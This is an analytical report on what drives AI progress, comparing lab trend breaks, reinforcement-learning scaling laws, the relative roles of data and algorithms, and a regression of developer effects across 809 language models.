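The frontier is whichever model is best at the time, so its trend can hide differences between labs. In a November 2026 comment, nostalgebraist split the trend by lab and found that the 2024 break was in OpenAI's trend. Anthropic's models didn't speed up until late 2025, when their slope also roughly doubled. Anthropic had been improving slightly faster than OpenAI before either break and was again slightly faster after both, so it caught up and took the lead.

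If the whole field had doubled its pace twice, progress would be four times as fast as before, and a third doubling might seem plausible. But two labs that each doubled their pace once, at different times, are more likely to have adopted the same thing. nostalgebraist asks why the break in Anthropic's trend shouldn't be explained simply by Anthropic adopting large-scale reasoning training later than OpenAI.

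METR prefers another explanation. *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) summarises METR's assessment that progress at Anthropic became about twice as fast while the growth of training compute did not speed up. METR guesses that AI help with the research caused most of the speedup, although it thinks other factors probably contributed in late 2025. It withheld the details of those factors.

nostalgebraist's best point against this is that nobody explains OpenAI's speed-up of 2024 by AI assistance, because coding agents were too weak then. So a lab's pace can double without it. The timing fits less well on Anthropic's side. Claude 3.7 Sonnet could already reason at length in February 2025, and it scored 10 points more on AECI than Claude 3.5 Sonnet had eight months earlier. If late adoption explains Anthropic's break, the cause must be the amount of reasoning training, since the first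 use of it came too early. Anthropic could settle much of this by publishing its RL compute over time.

Later scores may also help to decide between the two accounts. If late adoption caused the speed-up, the pace should have risen once and then held steady, whereas AI assistance should keep raising it, including at other labs. Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 in November 2026, 11.5 points above Fable 5's score in June, which is a rate of more than 25 points a year. Some of that gain may come from revisions to the index, because the score listed for GPT-6 Astra rose from 166 to 169 over the same period. Subtracting those three points still leaves about 20 a year. A single strong release can produce that rate, but the rate fits AI assistance somewhat better than a speed-up that ended in 2025.

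The dispute also affects how to read the rankings. Two hypothetical labs have equal talent, data and compute, and both score 125 and improve by 8 points a year. Lab A adopts reasoning training and speeds up to 15 points a year. Lab B does the same 15 months later, when A has reached about 144 and B only 135. The gap then stops growing, and it shrinks if B can learn from A's published results and skip some of A's mistakes. But anyone comparing the labs during those 15 months would find that A's models do better than their compute and release dates predict, which researchers call a developer effect. They might attribute it to better data or better researchers and expect the gap to keep growing by 7 points a year.

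Something like this seems to have happened between OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI led the frontier for most of the period after o1. By late 2025 and early 2026, according to Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch*, nearly all insiders agreed that Anthropic had pulled ahead in the areas that mattered. The change appeared later in the index, where OpenAI set every new record from December 2025 to April 2026 and Anthropic first took the lead in June. OpenAI was late with improvements to pretraining, if gw's account of its loss curve is right. Each lab was early with some methods and late with others, so a ranking from any one year partly reflects which methods each had adopted by then.

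### A new method or another thing to scale

Both sides of the argument about scale cite reinforcement learning (RL) as evidence. Critics of scaling call it a new method, since it improved OpenAI's models for two years without better pretraining. Supporters say it is another thing to scale, because labs got more from it by multiplying the compute. If the supporters are right, performance should improve predictably with RL compute, just as loss falls predictably with pretraining compute, and more compute should be able to make up for a weaker training recipe.

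Khatri and colleagues tested this with more than 400,000 GPU-hours of experiments. They found that the share of problems a model solves follows an S-shaped curve:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R is the share of held-out problems the model solves after training compute C, and R₀ is the share at the start. A is the ceiling, the share the model would approach with unlimited compute. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises.

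The team fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of training on a model with 8 billion parameters, and its extrapolation closely matched the results up to 100,000 GPU-hours. So additional RL compute brings predictable gains, as long as the training recipe is stable.

But more compute could not always make up for a weaker training recipe. Some changes to the recipe, such as keeping the chips busier, only helped models approach the same performance ceiling sooner, while others changed the ceiling itself. For example, the programs that write the attempts and those that update the model calculate slightly different probabilities. Using more precise arithmetic in the network's last layer reduced this mismatch and raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61.

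For example, suppose that a model starts at 0.30, with C_mid at 5,000 GPU-hours and B equal to 1. With the higher ceiling, it passes 0.52 after about 12,000 GPU-hours. With the lower ceiling, it never reaches that score, however much compute the lab uses, so the fix has no finite compute efficiency gain there. Even with the better recipe, doubling the compute past 50,000 GPU-hours adds little more than one percentage point.

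Some methods also looked better in short runs and worse in long ones. Khatri and colleagues connect this to the bitter lesson, since the methods worth having are those that keep improving with compute. A lab has to run large experiments, or extrapolate well from small ones, to find these methods, so having more compute helps it discover methods as well as apply them.

Other studies suggest that RL is harder to predict than pretraining. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) compares the S-shaped law with a simpler one in which performance rises by a fixed amount for every tenfold increase in compute. Most runs end long before the S-curve flattens, so both laws fit very well. In mathematics, their predictions were reliable up to about twice the compute used for fitting, but they varied more in coding and planning. For GPT-4's pretraining, OpenAI had extrapolated to up to 10,000 times the compute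 used for fitting.

Predictions can extend further in simpler settings. At Google DeepMind, Zheng, Lyle and colleagues trained agents to play two games, Starpilot and Craftax (*An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, 2026). Raw game scores rose too unevenly to extrapolate, so the team compared the agents' results on the same levels using Elo ratings, as in chess. Each tenfold increase in compute added about 241 Elo points in Starpilot and 224 in Craftax. On the usual Elo scale, this means an agent with ten times the compute would do better on roughly four levels in five. The trend held for up to 100 times more compute.

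Even so, Zheng and colleagues argue that there is no scaling law for arbitrary RL environments. As compute increased, the best model size in Craftax sometimes fell. An agent learns from data that its own behaviour produces, so as it gets better at one thing, it may stop collecting the experience it needs to learn another. Pretraining text does not change while a model learns. These agents were small networks, not language models, but language models also train on their own attempts during reinforcement learning.

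A measured ceiling may not be final either. *Does Scaling Reinforcement Learning Really Require More Training?* (2026) describes a way to create new versions of a model by combining the parameter updates saved during an RL run. In tests on a small mathematics model and a 7-billion-parameter coding model, some of these new versions beat every version measured during the original runs, with no further RL training.

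This evidence counts against the narrow claim that present methods need only more scale. OpenAI's gains came mostly from a new kind of training, and R1-Zero's 3.75% shows that the first step took little extra compute. The evidence fits the broader claim in Sutton's essay, that general methods which use compute work best in the end, because reinforcement learning is such a method and labs quickly began to scale it.

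Labs can't keep scaling RL at that speed for long. If a lab starts with RL at 3.75% of its pretraining compute, one tenfold increase brings it to 37.5% and a second to 375%. RL then uses more compute than pretraining, and another tenfold increase requires about eight times the total compute. Some of the fast progress since 2024 may therefore reflect how little RL the labs had done before. Frontier progress remained steady up to mid-2026, though better pretraining at OpenAI had begun to contribute by then.

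### What sets the ceiling

The ceiling in the formula applies to one model and one set of tasks, so a lab can also raise it by changing either. When Khatri and colleagues applied their recipe to a much larger model, the ceiling was higher. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) examines how pretraining relates to the results of reinforcement learning, using models that learn chess. A model's pretraining loss predicted its performance after extensive reinforcement learning more accurately than its performance beforehand. It also predicted the estimated ceiling.

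This supports Pachocki's view that other methods mostly use what pretraining has built, and it helps interpret the GPT-4o and o3 comparison. Two models with equal loss can differ by 22 points because one has had much more RL. But if chess is a good guide, a base model with lower loss should gain more from the same RL. Chess has fixed rules and a clear winner, so the link may be weaker for tasks such as writing software.

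Training data matters at both stages. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) compared how two families of open-weight models, Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen, learned from RL problem sets of different sizes. In mathematics, Llama models soon stopped improving with few problems and needed many more to continue. Qwen models did about equally well with few or many. One Qwen model that Alibaba had specialised for mathematics kept improving for 330 updates on a set of 8 problems.

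Qwen's advantage was smaller in science, where its models stopped improving sooner. The paper attributes this to a lack of pretraining on the subject. Larger sets of science problems also clearly helped after the early gains ran out. Two labs could therefore use the same RL algorithm and compute and still get different results, because one had more suitable pretraining text or a larger set of problems.

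## Training experiments that separate data from algorithms

Researchers can separate the effects of data and methods by training many small models and changing one thing at a time. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, did this for methods and credited most of the progress since 2012 to two changes whose benefit grows with compute. Patel and Han also varied the training text, and found that better text had helped more than better model recipes. The two results are compatible because the teams started from different models and scored them differently.

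### Removing inventions one at a time

According to an earlier statistical estimate, the compute efficiency of language models rose 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues looked for the inventions that could explain this estimate. They began with ablations, in which researchers replace one component of a system with an older one and measure how much worse the system gets. Their test model was a modern Transformer with 3.6 million parameters, trained on 20 tokens per parameter. One run took about 1.6 × 10¹⁵ FLOP, roughly 200 million times less than training GPT-3 took.

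For each component, they compared the compute that the old and new versions needed to reach a loss of 5.3, which every version they tested could reach. The components included the optimiser, the position encoding (which gives the network the order of the tokens), the activation function (which sets how each unit responds to its input) and normalisation (which keeps the numbers inside the network within a workable range).

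| Newer component | Older component | Compute efficiency gain |
|---|---|---|
| Normalisation before each block | Normalisation after each block | 1.87 |
| AdamW optimiser | SGD optimiser | 1.87 |
| Rotary position encoding | Sinusoidal position encoding | 1.44 |
| SwiGLU activation function | GeLU activation function | 1.17 |
| RMSNorm, a simpler normalisation | Layer normalisation | 1.09 |
| Newer learning-rate schedules | Older schedules | Under 1.05 |

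None of these changes halves the compute a model needs, and together they save less than the table suggests. Gundlach and colleagues reversed four of them at once to get a "Retro" Transformer, close to the original 2017 design. If the separate gains multiplied, the modern version would be 3.43 times as efficient as the Retro one, but it was only 1.33 times as efficient. The older parts worked better with one another than any of them did in a modern network. Multiplying the gains from separate experiments will therefore overstate the total.

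Replacing the LSTM with the complete modern Transformer gave a 6.3-fold gain at this scale. The team did not test datasets, tokenizers or mixture-of-experts networks, which pass each token through only a few of their many blocks. For these it used gains of about 3-fold, 1.6-fold and 2-fold from other research. Multiplying all four gains gives about 60-fold, far short of 22,000-fold.

### Gains that grow with compute

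Gundlach and colleagues attribute most of the shortfall to scale-dependent improvements, changes whose efficiency gain grows with training compute. They trained LSTMs and Transformers of increasing size on the same web text. The Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as the LSTM at about 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at about 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. The gap between the modern and Retro Transformers hardly changed with scale.

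Compute rose 30-fold between those two points and the gain rose about fourfold, so each tenfold increase in compute multiplied the gain by about 2.6. If that rate holds for another six and a half tenfold increases, the gain passes 13,000 at 10²³ FLOP. Gundlach and colleagues used a fuller calculation that also includes mixture-of-experts networks, and arrived at 21,400 for 2 × 10²³ FLOP, where a trend across notable models put the frontier in 2025:

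| Change | Gain at 2 × 10²³ FLOP |
|---|---|
| From the LSTM to a Transformer sized by OpenAI's 2020 advice | 846 |
| From OpenAI's advice to the Chinchilla balance of parameters and tokens | Almost 10 |
| All other changes | About 2.5 |

The switch to Transformers and the Chinchilla rebalancing make up 91% of the total gain on a logarithmic scale, which suits gains that multiply. The team calculated the rebalancing figure rather than measuring it in training runs. They assumed DeepMind's scaling law was right and worked out how much compute a developer would waste by following OpenAI's advice. The waste is negligible around 10²⁰ FLOP, which helps explain why nobody noticed the mistake until training runs became very large.

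These totals depend on a very long extrapolation. The largest Transformer runs used about 10¹⁸ FLOP and the largest LSTM runs less than 10¹⁷, so the frontier figure is more than two million times the compute of any LSTM the team trained. Over that range, small errors in the slope greatly change the result. If each tenfold increase in compute multiplied the gain by 2.2 instead of 2.6, the simple calculation above would give about 4,400 at 10²³ FLOP, a third as much.

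The slope may well be too steep. For 2017, it implies a 91-fold advantage for the Transformer, while earlier estimates at similar scales were 60-fold and 20- to 50-fold. Researchers have also spent much more time learning to scale Transformers than LSTMs, so better LSTM settings might narrow the gap. For 2023, Gundlach and colleagues originally accounted for a gain of 6,930 out of the 22,000. The paper's revised version puts the measured gains at 7.9 and 29 and lowers the 2023 total to 3,360. The finding that the Transformer's advantage grows with compute is much more certain than any of these totals.

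That finding means that estimates of algorithmic progress depend on how it is measured. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (Byrnes, 2026) describes a hypothetical field that switches from LSTMs to Transformers in 2018 and then invents nothing for seven years while its models get larger. If the Transformer's advantage grows tenfold over that range of compute, the usual statistical method counts this as a further tenfold improvement in algorithms. Comparing the field's models with a 2018 Transformer would show no algorithmic improvement.

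The research organisation Forethought calculates in *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* that the same inventions improve efficiency only 155-fold if training runs stay at 10¹⁸ FLOP, compared with 21,400-fold at the 2025 frontier. Without growth in compute, efficiency doubles about every 13 months instead of every 7, and most of the remaining gain still comes from the single switch to Transformers. Forethought also thinks that Gundlach and colleagues may have understated the effect of scale. Their paper uses a constant factor of 2 for the gain from mixture-of-experts networks, but two other studies found that this gain also grows with compute, and put it at 7 and 20.

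Progress on design has continued at small scale. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* examines the NanoGPT speedrun, a public competition to train a small GPT-2 model to a set loss on a set dataset as fast as possible. With data and model size fixed, efficiency improved about 1.6-fold a year. A commenter on Byrnes's post listed 15 techniques that Gundlach and colleagues had not tested in their earlier paper, including the optimiser Muon, which might be worth a factor of 2 by itself. The team replied that the paper covers only inventions up to 2023.

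Scale-dependent improvements can also widen the gap between labs. Suppose one lab has ten times the compute of another, and both adopt a new design whose gain rises 2.6-fold with each tenfold increase in compute. Measured by the compute the old design would need to match their results, the larger lab's lead grows from 10-fold to 26-fold. But leading labs have all used Transformers for years and can all read the Chinchilla paper, so neither change explains why one of them is ahead now. A more recent scale-dependent method that only one lab knew about could explain it.

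### Varying the text as well as the model

Gundlach and colleagues trained on a single collection of web text, so their experiments could not detect any gain from better data. Patel and Han designed theirs to detect such gains. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose a public collection of text and an openly published model recipe (the design, optimiser and training settings). The recipes range from GPT-2's to that of OLMo-2, a fully open model. The text collections range from OpenWebText, about 9 billion tokens from pages that Reddit users had linked to, to UltraFineWeb, which is far larger and uses much more sophisticated filtering.

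They trained models with these combinations at compute budgets from 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁹ FLOP, including all 49 pairs of recipe and text at about 3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. Every model used the same tokenizer. For each pair and budget, they tried different ratios of parameters to training tokens and kept the best. They scored the models on OLMES, a set of ten fairly easy benchmarks made up mostly of multiple-choice questions.

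Six years of better text gave a 12-fold gain in compute efficiency, so a model trained on the 2025 text needed about a twelfth of the compute to match the score of one trained on the 2019 text. Six years of better recipes gave a 3.7-fold gain. Patel and Han express this as 3.24 times more efficiency from data than from models. Because gains multiply, it is fairer to compare their logarithms, which attributes about two-thirds of the progress to data and one-third to recipes. Per year, efficiency grew by a factor of 1.51 from better text and 1.24 from better recipes.

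The improvements from the recipe and the text were also largely independent. A model that adds one effect for the recipe and one for the text explained 88% of the variance in scores, so a good recipe helped by about the same number of points whichever text it was paired with. The other 12% includes both interactions and noise, which can't be separated because Patel and Han trained each of the 49 pairs only once.

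Changing recipe and text together improved efficiency 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over the six years, which is less than the 44-fold improvement given by multiplying the separate gains of 12 and 3.7. Effects that add up in benchmark points need not multiply in compute, because an extra point can require far more compute at one level of performance than at another. Gundlach and colleagues found a similar shortfall when they combined changes to the Transformer.

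"Better data" in this experiment means text that improves the ten benchmark scores, so the ranking of datasets depends on the choice of benchmarks. Surprisingly, the Pile, a collection from 22 sources that include medical papers, computer code, patents and parliamentary debates, did much worse than the older OpenWebText. Its makers aimed for variety, but patents help little with everyday multiple-choice questions in English. The order might well have been different on a test of legal or programming knowledge.

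Patel and Han do not think their ratio applies directly to frontier models. Their largest runs used ten million times less compute than a run of 10²⁶ FLOP. A large model can store more than a small one, so its developers can be less selective about the quality of its text. Developers also train frontier models on far more tokens per parameter than in the Chinchilla balance, which makes it harder to discard text.

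The experiment may also undervalue better designs, which often helped mainly by making large runs possible. As models grow, training can become unstable or run out of memory, and much research goes into preventing this. A technique that stops a run of 10²⁵ FLOP from failing may have no measurable benefit at 10¹⁹ FLOP, where runs seldom fail. Patel and Han compare a modern recipe to a container ship, which is not necessarily faster than a sailboat but can carry thousands of tons through rough water.

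### Why the two studies disagree less than they seem to

| | Gundlach and colleagues | Patel and Han |
|---|---|---|
| Oldest design | LSTM | GPT-2, a Transformer |
| Training text | One collection | One collection for each year |
| Score | Loss | Ten benchmarks |
| Largest runs | About 10¹⁸ FLOP | 10¹⁹ FLOP |

Patel and Han's experiment doesn't measure either of the large gains in Gundlach and colleagues' total. The switch to Transformers had already happened by 2019. Patel and Han also looked for the best balance of parameters and tokens for every recipe, including those from before 2022, which removed the mistake that Chinchilla corrected. Their figure of 3.7 covers only later improvements, and the studies agree that changes to the Transformer in that period brought modest gains at small scale.

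The choice of score matters just as much. Loss on a fixed web collection measures how well a model predicts ordinary web pages, including advertisements and forum arguments. If a developer replaces half of those pages with textbooks, the model may get better at exam questions and worse at predicting advertisements, which would raise its benchmark scores but might not improve its loss on web text. Gundlach and colleagues left data out of their experiments for this reason, and took their factor of 3 for datasets from work by others. The same work attributes a tenfold gain to one carefully filtered collection, close to Patel and Han's figure.

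A rough calculation by Byrnes supports the same conclusion. nanochat, a small open model by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks. It cost about $73 to train, while GPT-2 cost about $43,000 seven years earlier. Byrnes suggests that this 600-fold saving combines factors of 6 from cheaper hardware, 5 from better learning algorithms, 2.5 from more efficient code and 8 from better text. These factors are guesses chosen to multiply to 600, but training on educational web pages very probably helped nanochat on tests of knowledge.

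### How developers improve text, and whether it still helps at scale

Most large public collections come from Common Crawl, an archive of web pages. Developers improve it mainly by discarding most of it. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, measured how much text remains after five common filters:

- Keeping only pages that a classifier recognises as English leaves 28%.
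- Removing pages that repeat themselves too much leaves 45%.
- Requiring at least two common English words, such as "the" or "with", leaves 50%.
- RefinedWeb, which combines these three rules with similar ones, leaves 13%.
- DCLM-Baseline, which also removes duplicates and keeps only pages that a quality classifier rates highly, leaves 2.1%.

Strict filters work well when a developer has only enough compute to train on a small part of the web. They work less well when compute is plentiful, because the model has to train on the same text many times. Mohri and colleagues started with a sample of 670 million tokens, of which DCLM-Baseline keeps about 14 million. A 10-billion-token training run goes through the whole sample 15 times, but through the filtered version about 700 times.

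With enough training, models of 330 million parameters or more reached a lower loss when trained on the unfiltered sample than on any of the five filtered versions. For the smallest model, with 15 million parameters, the unfiltered sample showed no sign of overtaking most of the filtered versions. *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering* (2024) had reported a similar pattern in models that learn from images and captions. Keeping only the best 10% to 20% of the data worked best in short runs, but looser filters worked better when training lasted up to 20 times as long.

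Larger models could even learn from text that looks useless. Mohri and colleagues added web pages with their words in random order to the training data, and models with 330 million parameters eventually did better with most of these mixtures than without the scrambled pages. A scrambled sentence about the capital of France still has "France" and "Paris" close together, so the model can learn that the two are related.

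These results don't mean that labs should stop filtering now. For a pool of 240 trillion tokens, Mohri and colleagues predict that unfiltered text will overtake RefinedWeb at around 10³⁰ FLOP, 10,000 times the compute of a 10²⁶ FLOP run. They extrapolate a long way to get this prediction, from samples of at most 10 billion tokens. It supports Patel and Han's suspicion that their 12-fold gain would be smaller at the frontier, but gives no reason to think that the gain would disappear.

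Developers can also use a model to write new training text. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) describes using a 1.7-billion-parameter model to rewrite each document up to 16 times, as questions, mathematics problems, FAQs or tables. Another model is then trained on the same content in different forms instead of on one document repeated 16 times.

The reported training compute leaves out the compute used to rewrite the text. Generating a token with a 1.7-billion-parameter model takes about 3.4 × 10⁹ FLOP, and training the study's largest model, which has 600 million parameters, on that token takes 3.6 × 10⁹. Counting both would nearly double the compute for that model and raise it about 20-fold for a model with 30 million parameters. A lab can spread the rewriting compute across many models by reusing the text, but some of the apparent gain from better data still comes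 from uncounted compute. Patel and Han did not test synthetic text, so their 12-fold gain includes neither its benefits nor the compute needed to generate it.

### The argument that algorithmic progress is mostly data progress

Before Patel and Han's experiment, the AI researcher Beren Millidge had argued in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* that forecasters credit algorithms with the gains that compute doesn't explain, when most of those gains come from better data. In his view, few new algorithms of the preceding years had a large effect. The main exception was reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, which he noted also depends heavily on its datasets. Over the same period, labs had moved from raw web pages to synthetic and expert-written material aimed at the abilities they wanted their models to have.

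Millidge gives Phi and Qwen3 as examples of improvement at a fixed size and amount of compute. Phi is a series of small Microsoft models whose developers relied on carefully selected and synthetic text in the style of textbooks. Alibaba's Qwen3 has almost the same design as Meta's older Llama 2 but performs far better. Millidge compares this to the Flynn effect, the long rise in human IQ scores during the twentieth century. A child prepared for an exam since birth will beat an equally gifted child who grew up in the jungle. Likewise, Llama 2 would probably answer more questions correctly than Qwen3 about obscure forum posts from 2008, but tests don't include such questions.

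The examples are suggestive, but they are not controlled experiments. Qwen3's training set was both larger and better, and training a model of the same size on more data takes more compute. Other models generated Phi's synthetic text, and Phi's compute total excludes the compute used to train them. Millidge admits to offering little detailed evidence and proposes training models with a 2022 and a 2025 recipe, each on both 2022 and 2025 data, with the same compute, to see where the gains come from. Patel and Han's experiment is close to this, and its result matches Millidge's prediction, though it used small models and public text.

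Another difficulty is deciding what counts as data. A commenter on Byrnes's post argued that improvements in synthetic text should count as algorithmic, because better algorithms produce it. AlphaGo Zero, for instance, learned from games it played against itself, and few people would credit its success to data collection. Reinforcement learning raises the same difficulty, because its tasks and its training method are useless without each other.

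Anson Ho of Epoch AI accepts much of Millidge's case but doubts that it fully accounts for the measured rate of progress. Researchers have tried to exclude distilled models and synthetic data from some statistical estimates, which still show very fast progress. But capabilities had kept rising over the previous year without much growth in training compute. Ho thinks better data is a more likely cause of that rise than scale-dependent algorithms, which need more compute to deliver larger gains.

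A prominent supporter of the argument has partly withdrawn it. The supporter's post on the forum LessWrong reprinted Millidge's essay under the same title and cited Gundlach and colleagues as evidence. Readers objected that the paper accounts for all but a factor of about 3 of the 22,000-fold gain without any contribution from data. Fogelson, one of the paper's authors, replied that the team did not claim that data must account for the rest, or that it explains improvements in capability more broadly. The post's author then added a correction, and later wrote that the title overclaims. The author still thinks that data explains a fair amount of progress, but now sees compute as the main driver. Millidge's own argument did not depend on the paper, which could not test it because it did not vary the data.

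### What an experiment at frontier scale would need to vary

Comparing finished models from different labs cannot show whether data or methods made the difference. DeepMind's 2021 model Gopher reached the same score on the HellaSwag benchmark as Cerebras-GPT and Pythia, two families of open models from 2023, with about a tenth of their compute. A commenter cited this as a large gain that came from neither distillation nor synthetic data. Byrnes answered that Gopher's training text contained about 20 times as much material from books, so data could explain the whole difference. Better settings that DeepMind never published could also explain it.

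A controlled test of why lab A's models outperform lab B's would train models with each lab's recipe on each lab's text. Data would explain the gap if A's text produced better models with either recipe, and methods would explain it if A's recipe produced better models on either text. Each combination would need its own best balance of parameters and tokens, since better text may call for fewer tokens per parameter.

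The test would also need several compute budgets, because both kinds of gain can change with scale. Running each of the four combinations once at 10²³, 10²⁴ and 10²⁵ FLOP would take about 4.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. That is less than half of the 10²⁶ FLOP that Anthropic gives as an upper limit for most of its 2026 models, so a large lab could run the test. If a 12-fold data advantage at 10¹⁹ FLOP shrank to twofold at 10²⁵, data would matter less at the frontier than small experiments suggest. If it stayed at 12-fold, Millidge's claim would be much stronger.

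The researchers would have to vary post-training separately, because text that makes little difference to a base model might determine how much the model later gains from reinforcement learning, as the experiments with Qwen and Llama suggest. They would give every base model the same reinforcement learning, then repeat the comparison with different sets of tasks. The evaluation would need benchmarks that neither lab had trained for, as well as loss per character on several kinds of text. The researchers would also have to count the compute used to produce any synthetic data.

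The main obstacle is that two rival labs would have to share their training text and recipes, at least with a trusted third party. A single lab could run a simpler version by training models on each combination of its 2023 and 2026 text and recipes. That would show what drove its own progress, but not why it ranks above or below its competitors.

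## Statistical comparisons of developers

Rival labs don't share their training text and recipes, so outsiders have to compare finished models. If the scores, release dates and training compute of enough models are known, a regression can estimate how much better one company's models perform than their compute and release date predict. The most detailed study of this kind attributes most frontier progress to compute, but also finds that some companies need far less compute than others to reach the same score.

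### A regression on 809 models

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, collected 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. Most are open-weight models from a public leaderboard. The team measured performance on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, corrected the scores for lucky guesses, and calculated training compute as 6 × parameters × tokens. They then fitted this equation:

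ln(y / (1 − y)) = β₀ + β log₁₀(C) + period + developer + ε

Here y is the model's score as a fraction and C is its training compute. The left side is the log-odds of the score, which is 0 at 50% and about 1.1 at 75%. The period term has one value for each of three stretches of about nine to twelve months, and captures gains that all developers share. The developer term captures a company's lasting advantage over small developers. The last term, ε, is the remainder, which the study treats as specific to each model.

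The estimate of β is 0.789, so ten times the compute multiplies the odds by e^0.789, or about 2.2. That would raise a score of 50% to 69%. Dividing any other coefficient by β shows how much compute it is worth. For Microsoft, whose coefficient is 1.407:

1.407 / 0.789 ≈ 1.78, and 10^1.78 ≈ 60

A typical Microsoft model therefore did as well as a small developer's model from the same period with 60 times the compute. The same calculation gives a factor for each company:

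| Developer | Coefficient | Standard error | Compute factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 1.412 | 0.070 | 61 |
| Microsoft | 1.407 | 0.086 | 60 |
| 01.AI | 1.071 | 0.159 | 23 |
| xAI | 0.890 | 0.745 | 13 |
| OpenAI | 0.805 | 0.692 | 10 |
| Anthropic | 0.740 | 0.663 | 9 |
| Qwen (Alibaba) | 0.667 | 0.198 | 7 |
| Google | 0.627 | 0.198 | 6 |
| Meta | 0.535 | 0.278 | 5 |
| DeepSeek | 0.282 | 0.224 | 2 |

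Across all the models, compute explains 32% of the variation in scores, and developer effects explain 14 to 18%. Almost half of the variation is specific to individual models. Among models from the ten major developers, one at the 90th percentile of efficiency needs 41 times less compute than one at the 10th, after controlling for company and date. The gap between the most and least efficient companies in the table is smaller, at about 27-fold.

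Shared progress amounted to a factor of 7.5 between the first and last periods, or roughly 3.5 a year. All of it came between the first and second periods. The coefficient is 0.702 for the second period and 0.692 for the third, so the study finds no further shared gain after mid-2024.

Mertens and colleagues conclude that compute explains 80 to 90% of performance at the frontier. They compare Llama 2 70B, the best model of the first period, with GPT-4.5, the best of the last. The score rose from 30.2% to 84.6%, and the regression divides the rise as follows:

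| Source of the change | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|
| Scaling | +2.9 |
| Shared progress | +0.7 |
| Developer | +0.3 |
| Model-specific | −1.3 |
| Total | +2.5 |

On these figures, the 5,000-fold increase in compute alone would have raised the score by more than it actually rose. The developer term is small because OpenAI's estimated efficiency is only about twice Meta's.

### How far to trust the frontier result

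OpenAI has not published GPT-4.5's training compute. For 16 models, including GPT-4.5, Mertens and colleagues used parameter and token estimates from the website LifeArchitect.ai, which imply about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP for GPT-4.5. A commenter on Scher's (2025) LessWrong post, *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60× per year*, uses about 2 × 10²⁶, a twentieth as much. With the lower figure and the same β, scaling contributes +1.9 instead of +2.9, and the model-specific term shrinks from −1.3 to −0.3. Compute would then account for about three-quarters of the rise instead of all of it.

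The team also repeated the analysis without those 16 models. DeepSeek V3 is then the best model of the last period, at 73.2%, and scaling contributes +1.5. The two scores imply a total rise of 1.8, but the study's table lists 2.5, apparently carried over from the GPT-4.5 comparison.

This check seems to overstate DeepSeek's compute. DeepSeek V3 is a mixture-of-experts network that uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token. The study gives its compute as 10^25.8 FLOP, which is 6 × 671 billion parameters × 14.8 trillion training tokens. Counting only the active parameters gives 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, close to the 3.8 × 10²⁴ that Scher quotes from Epoch AI for a later model built on V3. Scaling would then contribute only about +0.5 of the 1.8, and DeepSeek would look far more efficient than its place at the bottom of the table suggests.

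Compute also made less difference among large models. When Mertens and colleagues fitted the equation to the 61 larger models from major developers, β fell to 0.467. At that value, a 5,000-fold increase in compute adds 1.7 to the log-odds instead of 2.9, and shared progress is equivalent to multiplying compute by about 50 instead of 7.5. These estimates are uncertain too, since 61 models are few for an equation with a dozen terms, and errors in the compute figures would lower the estimate of β.

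The main analysis also leaves out ten reasoning models, including o1, because the data did not include the compute they use while answering. With those models included, frontier progress depends less on scale, although compute remains the largest factor. Leaving them out may help explain why shared progress seems to stop in mid-2024, just before OpenAI released o1. Compute was clearly a major cause of progress up to early 2025, but 80 to 90% is probably too high an estimate of its share, and the study does not cover the reinforcement learning that labs scaled up afterwards.

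### Why the study cannot rank the leading labs

The standard errors for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI are almost as large as the coefficients. An approximate 95% interval for OpenAI is −0.55 to 2.16, so its models could be from five times less efficient than a small developer's to about 550 times more efficient.

Those errors are for comparisons with small developers. The error in the gap between two leading labs could be smaller, because all three estimates depend on the same β. But the gaps are also small. xAI's coefficient is 0.15 above Anthropic's, a 1.5-fold difference in efficiency, while outsiders' figures for GPT-4.5's compute differ 20-fold. Overestimating a lab's compute tenfold lowers its estimated developer effect by 0.789, about as much as OpenAI's entire estimated advantage.

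A fixed developer effect also assumes that each lab's advantage stayed the same from 2022 to 2025. Mertens and colleagues had too few models per company to test this, so any change over time ends up in the model-specific term. A lab that adopted an important method early and lost its lead a year later would look like an average lab with unusually varied models.

Nvidia and Microsoft have the largest and most precisely estimated effects, yet neither company led the frontier. Microsoft trained its Phi models partly on synthetic text from larger models. Nvidia made Minitron 4B by cutting down a larger model and training the result on that model's outputs. The study counts only 10^21.4 FLOP for Minitron, which leaves out the compute used to train the larger model.

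Minitron is also part of the study's main result about small models. It scored 18.0% with a fiftieth of the compute of Google's Flan-UL2, which scored 16.6%. Mertens and colleagues attribute this reduction about equally to shared progress and developer effects. With small developers included, the least compute needed to pass 15% fell about 8,000-fold. Companies therefore differ in their ability to make models that need little compute. But distillation can account for part of that difference, and distillation doesn't show how to build the first model that reaches a given level.

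### Data can appear in every term

The regression has no term for data. Extra tokens count as scaling, as they do in the effective-compute calculation, but gains from better text can appear in any of the other three terms. If a lab replaces poor text with a private archive of technical writing, the gain appears in the developer term, or in the model-specific term if only one of its models uses the archive. If most of its rivals buy similar archives in the same year, the gain is counted as shared progress.

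Mertens and colleagues list high-quality datasets among the possible causes of the developer effect, along with fine-tuning, teacher models and good engineering. The finding that compute explains most of the frontier does not mean that data explains little, or that the developer effect is mostly data.

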